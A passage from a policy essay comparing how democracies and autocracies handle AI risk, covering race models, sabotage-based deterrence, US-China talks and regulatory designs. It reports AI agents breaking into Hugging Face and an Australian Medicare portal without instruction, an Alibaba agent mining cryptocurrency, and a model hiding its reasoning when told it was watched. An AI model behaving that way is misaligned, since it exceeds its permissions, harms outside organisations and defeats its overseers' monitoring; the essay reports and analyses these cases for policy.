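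In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Reiter (2010) replies that Vietnam may be an exception, and that elected leaders had broad political support in the other disputed wars he examines. He concedes that governments sometimes plan wars in secret, which prevents the open debate his theory depends on. He also accepts that civilian leaders can trust military advice too readily, as Israel's did before invading Lebanon in 1982. Both concessions matter for AI because companies keep their most advanced work secret and officials often depend on the developers for technical advice.

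The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a harder case for defenders of deliberation. Before the invasion, the US House of Representatives authorised force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23, and the British House of Commons then approved the war by 412 to 149. Both governments justified the war mainly by Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the key judgments in the main intelligence assessment either overstated the evidence or were unsupported by it.

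Hundreds of legislators reviewed the case for war in Iraq, but most relied on the same intelligence, and few members of Congress read the full classified assessment. The legislators' votes therefore added much less independent judgment than one would expect from so many people. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Voters did not quickly punish the leaders responsible. George W. Bush won re-election in 2004 and Tony Blair in 2005.

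Iraq also shows a problem with the statistics on victory. Under the method Reiter defends, a war is judged by whether an army achieved its military goals. The invasion met that standard within weeks, but a country can win a war that was a terrible mistake to start. France and Germany, also democracies, refused to take part.

### Known hazards and Covid-19

Deliberation can also fail by leaving a known danger in place. By the mid-1960s doctors had strong evidence that asbestos caused cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing it in 1989, after a decade of work. Two years later, a federal court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that this was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type still imported, until 2024. The court's veto kept a hazard legal for more than 30 years, much as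 the vetoes in Congress preserve the status quo in AI. Directive governments could have acted faster, but many did not want to, including Russia, which is still the world's largest producer of asbestos.

Covid-19 exposed weaknesses in both kinds of government. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later they sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, and within about two months they had stopped most transmission in the country. Mainland China had reported about 5,200 deaths by the end of November 2022, while the United States, with a quarter of the population, had reported more than a million. The Chinese count was incomplete, but undercounting does not explain the whole difference.

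Waiting for official permission caused some of the American delays. After the government declared an emergency in early February 2020, laboratories that had developed their own Covid tests needed authorisation from the drug regulator before using them on patients. The official test was faulty, and the regulator did not relax the rule until 29 February, so hospitals that could have tested for the virus had to wait for most of that month while it spread.

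China later held on to its successful policy for too long. Vaccines and milder variants had made it possible to reopen more safely, but the state kept spending heavily on mass testing and lockdowns. At the end of November 2022 only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Protests broke out in several cities, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions, at the start of winter. A 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died in the next two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. Officials had reported about 60,000 hospital deaths by mid-January.

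New Zealand also suppressed the virus, but vaccinated most of its older people before letting it spread, and its total deaths from 2020 to 2022 were close to normal. Its government ordered people to stay at home in March 2020 with very little deliberation. A court later ruled that the order was justified but unlawful for its first nine days. Few countries could have copied New Zealand exactly, because it is an island nation that could close its borders. Still, it acted as quickly as a directive government and remained open to challenge when the facts changed.

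### Two AI incidents in 2026

Historical cases are only rough parallels for errors with AI, but two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show who notices such errors today. In both, AI agents in training or testing broke into another organisation's computers without being told to.

In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. They count about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting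 harder* (2026) also reports.

The other break-in happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from government emails and text messages. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

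| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Victim knew of the break-in | 11 September | By 16 July |
| Public knew of the break-in | Late September | 16 July |
| Detailed account from outside OpenAI | 23 November | 26 August |

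OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Medicare break-in and another 29 to report it. It emailed a public address for security tips, where staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials heard of the break-in nine days after the email was sent. The government's delay was much shorter than OpenAI's, but the public probably learned of it only because a senator asked for the documents.

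OpenAI found the Australian break-in while reviewing past training runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving misaligned agents. The search occupied about 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. Only OpenAI had the records, so no victim or regulator could have done it.

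The outside evaluators, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, added an account that did not come from the company under investigation. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI still did not disclose some things.

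METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to find what caused the behaviour. The law gives air-crash investigators comparable access, whereas METR's access depended on OpenAI's consent.

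Australia's parliament added public pressure at a hearing on 6 October, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and agreed that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it. He said OpenAI would welcome a law making such reports mandatory, which the government is considering. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the hearing it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases.

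OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Australians can vote out a government that fails to protect Medicare, but they have no say over the American officials who regulate OpenAI. Sen's mechanism works best when the people harmed can punish those responsible, but much of the harm from frontier AI may fall on people in other countries.

These incidents are evidence for public challenge, but very little evidence for or against independent consent, because no outside body had to approve either test before it began. Even the Chinese rules, or an American law requiring approval before release, would have missed both break-ins, because the models were still inside the company. Axios reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't think better security alone will solve the problem.

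### Incidents at Chinese laboratories

The closest Chinese parallel on the public record comes from Alibaba. In a paper published at the end of 2025, researchers there reported that an agent called ROME had opened a connection from the company's cloud to an outside computer during training and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The team first suspected an ordinary security breach when the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic, then traced the activity to the agent.

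The researchers published this voluntarily, which counts in Alibaba's favour. There is no public record of outside evaluators examining the incident or of Chinese officials questioning the company about it. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a simpler lapse at DeepSeek, which had left a database containing users' conversations open to the internet. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

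China may well have quicker procedures for informing the government. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to officials within four hours, or one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia what it already knew. But under the Chinese rules, companies mainly report to the state, and officials decide what everyone else learns. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained it. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

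A comparison of known AI incidents would be biased against the United States, because companies, victims and legislators there have disclosed more of them. Historical counts of disasters have the same bias. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area, and the Soviet government did not officially acknowledge it until 1989.

### How far the record applies to frontier AI

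Much of this evidence rests on very few cases. Jones and Olken studied 57 deaths of leaders, and the count of wars that democracies fought to a result is 28. The two AI incidents involved the same company, and neither caused a catastrophe. Statistics on growth and military victory also measure ordinary success and failure, while the case for deliberation depends mainly on rare, irreversible disasters. The variation between autocrats suggests that autocracies make more extreme mistakes, because a system with more extreme leaders should produce them, but that is an inference from economic data.

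Autocrats with a party or legislature around them had less effect on growth than those without one. This may be the finding most relevant to deliberation, because it concerns constraints on a leader rather than elections. Democratic governments can escape such constraints too. Johnson's advisers discussed the odds in Vietnam in private, and an American company can start a dangerous test without consulting any outsiders. The United States cannot count on democracies' better record carrying over to AI unless its institutions examine the decisions that matter.

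The speed of AI is a more serious difficulty. Reporters had weeks or months to notice a famine before most of its victims died, and governments had time to send food. The agent in Australia needed about an hour in the early morning to move from one government website to another and break into it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened OpenAI's warning on a Friday afternoon and began checking the following Monday whether the flaw was real. If an agent did irreversible damage at that speed, a free press and parliament could only explain it afterwards.

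## How one state's caution changes its rival's

An American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, but governments and companies also respond deliberately to what their rivals do. If American developers took more care, Chinese developers might feel safe enough to do the same, or they might see a chance to overtake them. Their response would affect how much danger both countries face, as well as which one leads, because an accident in either could harm both.

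Researchers have studied these reactions with simple mathematical models of races. The models help show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but the percentages they produce are not forecasts.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

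A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.5, and it would rather do that than lose. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3. At that point the laggard could catch up only by abandoning every precaution, so it would gain nothing by winning. The leader wins, but its safety level of 0.3 leaves the world with a 70% chance of disaster.

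The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set to 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
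|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does, partly because the best team is then more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is very high, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

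### What an open debate gives away

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in most versions of this model. Two teams that know nothing about their own strength each have an even chance of winning, so they have a lot to lose from carelessness. If each team learns only its own capability, weak teams take more risks. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong, closely matched teams will both cut corners on safety. On this reasoning, a country whose hearings and published tests reveal its exact capability could be making everyone less safe.

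Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace part of this result to the rule that the highest score always wins. They add luck to the race and call the weight of performance relative to luck "decisiveness". In their simulation of two very hostile states, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.3 higher after subtracting precautions would win about 86% of the time. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and public knowledge helps because a state that knows it is far behind stops taking risks to win.

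The early work on the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing discoveries about fission. As the estimates narrowed, governments could see that more effort would probably produce a weapon. American scientists began to conceal their results, and the United States spent heavily on the project. By the same logic, openness about AI should become more dangerous as the remaining steps to a decisive system become clearer.

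But a parliament reveals more about how careful its country intends to be than about how capable its AI is. Anyone can test a model once a company sells it, and the models that companies keep in-house seldom come up in public hearings. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can be adapted to show what happens when a rival learns how careful a country will be. Suppose that the leader in the earlier example, 0.3 ahead at an enmity of 1, passes a law requiring complete safety, and its rival believes that the law will hold. The rival can now win with a safety level just under 0.7, whereas before it could not have won even with a safety level of zero. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%, but the cautious country loses the race.

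That outcome supports both sides of the dispute about deliberation. The leader loses its lead by being cautious, as Sacks would expect, but its caution also lets the rival take more care. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could require complete safety and still win.

### When a lead makes countries careful

In that model, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that this does not always hold when states can wait. In each period, a state can deploy its current technology or wait until it understands the technology better, but the laggard may catch up while the leader waits.

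If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win even by taking large risks, the laggard waits. The leader is then under less pressure to rush, and the danger rises if the laggard catches up. But if hostility is high and the laggard is close enough to have a real chance of winning, it deploys a system it barely understands. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete with a system it understands better.

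An American slowdown that let China catch up could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how much Beijing fears losing. China's policies have mostly concerned using AI in the economy, which suggests that this fear is moderate, so a comfortable American lead looks safer. That would change if Chinese leaders came to believe that the winner would dominate them, and race rhetoric is worrying partly because it could encourage that belief.

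Stafford and colleagues also warn that safety research can raise the overall risk if it makes a dangerous technology only slightly safer, because a state that had been afraid to use the technology may now decide that it is safe enough. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, since they might have used it anyway.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to think a democracy would become less careful when it races against an autocracy. They assume that a disaster is worse for a democracy than for an autocracy, citing evidence that democracies try harder to limit casualties in war. An autocratic rival therefore takes fewer precautions, and the democracy responds by taking fewer than it would against another democracy. The result depends on that assumption, but China's long zero-Covid policy shows that an autocracy can go to great lengths to avoid some kinds of harm.

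In the basic model only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, but in a more worrying extension the loser's tests can cause one too. Each state then controls only part of the risk, so it benefits less from its own caution and takes less care. AI seems to fit this extension, because OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers while still in training or testing, and a developer in second place could have the same kind of accident.

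### Racing for a decisive prize

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions, which make a race most attractive, should expect a race to go badly.

One danger is war. A country that expects to end up at America's mercy has a reason to attack the American project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hopes won't lead to nuclear war. China would lack that reason if it didn't understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States could try to hide the project, but satellites can see data centres of the necessary size, and Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project. China might also hold back because it expected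 to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

The United States could also lose control of the AI system it built, which would be especially dangerous if that system could defeat any army. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in ability. During such a jump, the methods that controlled the previous system may stop working, and developers would have little time to invent new ones.

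Even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it. The few people in charge of a system that can overpower foreign armies could use it at home, for example in a coup. A hurried and secret project would give voters and legislators little chance to prevent this.

These arguments work only against a race for a decisive advantage. A government that wants AI to make its factories more productive, or hopes to stay a few months ahead, doesn't need to believe that AI offers such an advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and regard general technological competition with China as a separate policy.

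### Two dilemmas

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race for superintelligence make it a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to. Many people instead think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The payoffs for the trust dilemma below are Katzke and Futerman's, and higher numbers are better. The prisoner's dilemma is an invented variation that raises only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to 12.

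| | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | US 10, China 10 | US 10, China 10 |
| Only the US races | US 2, China 0 | US 12, China 0 |
| Only China races | US 0, China 2 | US 0, China 12 |
| Both race | US 1, China 1 | US 1, China 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets 12 instead of 10 by racing if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races, so it always races. In the trust dilemma, it should race only if it thinks China probably will. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/9.

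This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspectors wouldn't need to be certain that a rival was keeping its word. But one in nine is a very low threshold, and it depends on the numbers they chose. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need *p* to be above 50%. If it were worth 9.9, *p* would need to be above 90%.

Whether states can cooperate depends on whether their leaders would rather win alone or have nobody win. A leader who believes, as Trump does, that "whoever wins AI wins" will probably prefer to win alone, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a leader has underestimated the dangers.

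They also show how a country that takes those dangers seriously might race anyway. In their example, American officials think their own project has a 10% chance of escaping control. They also think that if they stop, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which they consider as bad as losing control. So they keep building. Good evidence that lowered the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the officials' concern for humanity stayed the same.

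Getting such evidence may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose other military secrets. Treaties work better when inspectors can tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also train commercial models in enormous data centres, so an inspector would need to know what was running inside to tell the two apart.

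### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect countries to attack a rival's bid for superintelligence, but want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

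They describe a series of escalating steps a government could take against a rival's AI project, beginning with spying. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, missiles. In their account, no state that knew its rivals could do this would attempt a bid for dominance.

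Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because data centres are so hard to protect. Building a large one underground would take three to five times as long, and an insider or a hacker could still compromise it. They advise governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means, to put data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They equally oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, which they expect China would try to stop.

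Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack that nobody could mistake, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on a guess about how close its rival is. A company could be using AI to speed up its own research in a data centre that looks the same from outside as it did a year earlier. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but if it acted on suspicion, it might start a war after mistaking a coding assistant for something more dangerous.

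Sabotage may also achieve less than its advocates hope. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. An AI company with several data centres and copies of its models could probably recover too.

Accidents make the escalation ladder even more dangerous. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if an incident like the OpenAI break-ins involved the United States and China, it is unclear how either would convince the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack. Convincing the other side would be even harder if both countries already expected sabotage.

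MAIM would also move some of the most serious decisions about AI out of public view. American presidents approve covert operations and tell only a few members of Congress, so even a deliberative state would govern this part of AI by command. The threat of sabotage probably discourages a country from announcing a bid for supremacy, but it works poorly against a rival whose companies improve their models a little every month.

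### Whose promise to slow down is believable

A mutual slowdown requires each side to believe the other's promises, and deliberative and directive states struggle with this in different ways. Deliberative states find it hard to cheat in secret. If Congress capped the size of training runs, the law would be public, companies could challenge it in court, employees could report violations, and journalists would look for them. Chinese officials could follow much of this through news reports.

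The next government may not keep the promise. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from a 30-year-old treaty limiting missile defences. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A statute would last longer than an executive order like Biden's on AI, which Trump revoked within a day of taking office. Congressional elections matter less. In VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that November's midterms will increase Beijing's uncertainty, but only within limits.

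A directive state can commit itself faster than a deliberative one. Xi Jinping has no term limit, so his word could also bind China for longer than any American president's could bind the United States. But outsiders have more trouble checking whether a directive state is keeping its commitments. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the work went on in closed cities that most maps left out. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. The government blamed tainted meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until 1992.

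Directive states can open themselves to inspection when their leaders want to. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors into its bases and destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. Its promise to disarm was believable because of the inspections, not the character of the Soviet government. Katzke and Futerman similarly have little trust in public pledges, because no loss of reputation could outweigh a threat to a country's survival. A state under verification can still be tempted to cheat, but it can't expect to go unnoticed.

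For a pause of a few months, the United States would probably be the more believable partner, since cheating would be hard to hide and the pause could fall between elections. A 20-year agreement would be harder to trust, because China would have to rely on the winners of five presidential elections. American openness also has a large gap, because Washington can't assure Beijing about work inside companies it doesn't monitor. OpenAI itself took almost two months to discover one of the break-ins by its own agents. Disclosure laws would therefore help in diplomacy as well as at home.

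In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a pact that each side would keep out of self-interest. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries, much as nuclear powers have offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that don't build bombs. If leading is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. The United States is now doing nearly the opposite by withholding chips from China, which protects its lead but leaves it with less to offer in exchange for restraint.

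### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments have so far agreed on steps that require very little trust. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi decided to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, thinks the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who is at each end. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Trump said in September that he didn't want to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

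Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that in the next stage the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. They would also have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA points out that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his account beside one from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's account is much more specific, but it is one official's spoken summary. In 2024,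 by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both published statements that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent described the conversation accurately, Trump and Xi have extended that principle well beyond nuclear weapons, but have not yet defined a "major" action or said how anyone would check compliance.

The title of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) overstates the outcome these details describe. The article also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining the term. No account of the meeting includes a limit on how fast either country may develop AI, how much compute it may use, or when it may release a model. On the day of the summit, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the leaders' opposite positions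 in its title. The American rule on China's use of overseas data centres took effect the same day, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks, which fits the idea that the country in the lead can be more cautious. But Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The exchange on testing may be the most useful part of what the two sides have planned. Beijing has treated American warnings about AI partly as a pretext for holding China back, and its officials would have less reason to do so if their own engineers could run the same tests and get the same alarming results.

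## Ways to make deliberation faster

Governments could respond faster to dangerous AI models by debating the necessary powers in advance, just as a town council decides years before a fire that the brigade may break down doors. Legislators spend much of their time on AI agreeing what to forbid, who may forbid it and how a company can object. They can settle all of that before anyone knows which model will cause trouble.

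Suppose an American company finishes training a model that can break into the control systems of power grids far better than any earlier model, and a Chinese company will have an equally capable one in six months. Holding back the American model can give grid operators up to six months to repair their software, but it can't keep this ability out of the world for longer than that. Officials would have to learn about the ability early, have the power to stop the release, and know when to lift the hold. Six designs would divide these tasks differently.

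| Design | Debated beforehand | Who acts | How fast | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing regulator | Which dangers count and what proof is enough | The regulator | Weeks or months of tests, then an order within a day | The regulator or a court |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | What they may see and whom they must tell | Evaluators raise the alarm, but someone else has to stop the work | Days | The company, if it admits them voluntarily |
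| Waiting period | Its length and which models it covers | The company, without an order | At once | The legislature; otherwise it runs out by itself |
| Trigger threshold | The measurement and the response to it | The company, without an order | As soon as the result is in | A regulator, once safeguards improve |
| Narrow rules, often revised | A general duty, written into law | An agency | Weeks for an emergency rule, often over a year for an ordinary one | The agency, a court or the legislature |
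| Expiry date | How long a power lasts | Nobody has to | On the date | The legislature, by renewing the power |

### A standing regulator

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an airliner may carry passengers. He runs one of the companies it would regulate, so he has a stake in its standards. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

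This design works fairly well for the power-grid model. If testers found the hacking ability after six weeks, the regulator could forbid the release that day, and grid operators would have another four and a half months before the Chinese model arrived.

It works less well when the tests are inconclusive. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's Astra. The model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

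A testing law therefore has to specify what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Amodei's June text supports two different rules. He writes that a model should stay off the market if it does not meet high safety standards, which puts the burden of proof on the company, but his list of powers lets the government act against a model that presents unacceptable risks, which puts the burden on the government. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably predict what a model might do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

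The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A House committee later found that some of the employees acting for the FAA had not passed on safety concerns. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA also takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, so an AI regulator with similar powers would have to work faster.

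### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The June proposal focused on release, but a model can do harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did during training and testing. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz prints their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

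In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, though in 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones.

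His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators and give them much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination could be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

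*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, welcomed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, Washington dismissed it as a hoax, and Beijing objected to its export controls. OpenAI later agreed to admit evaluators too, and Amodei says the voluntary White House accord called for similar steps.

Evaluators could find the power-grid model's ability while it was still in training, which might add weeks to the time for repairs. They have also already informed outsiders, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. After METR reported from inside Anthropic, several well-known forecasters shortened their estimates of how soon AI could take over AI research. Mowshowitz was surprised that the forecasters had needed METR to believe what the companies were already saying. But people have reason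 to discount a company's claims about its own products, and independent evaluators can check those claims.

However, the evaluators may not see enough. Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who finds a danger also can't stop anything unless someone with authority acts on the warning.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the arrangement lets an industry choose its own regulator. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and imposes heavy fines on those that refuse. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company or its funders pay them well,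 they may end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic.

Legal backing would address much of this, but it doesn't guarantee speed. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open warnings about it and had not forced the bank to fix the problems. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in one day. An evaluator's warning would need a deadline for the company to respond, and an official who could act if the company missed it.

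### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his ideas into an outline for a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

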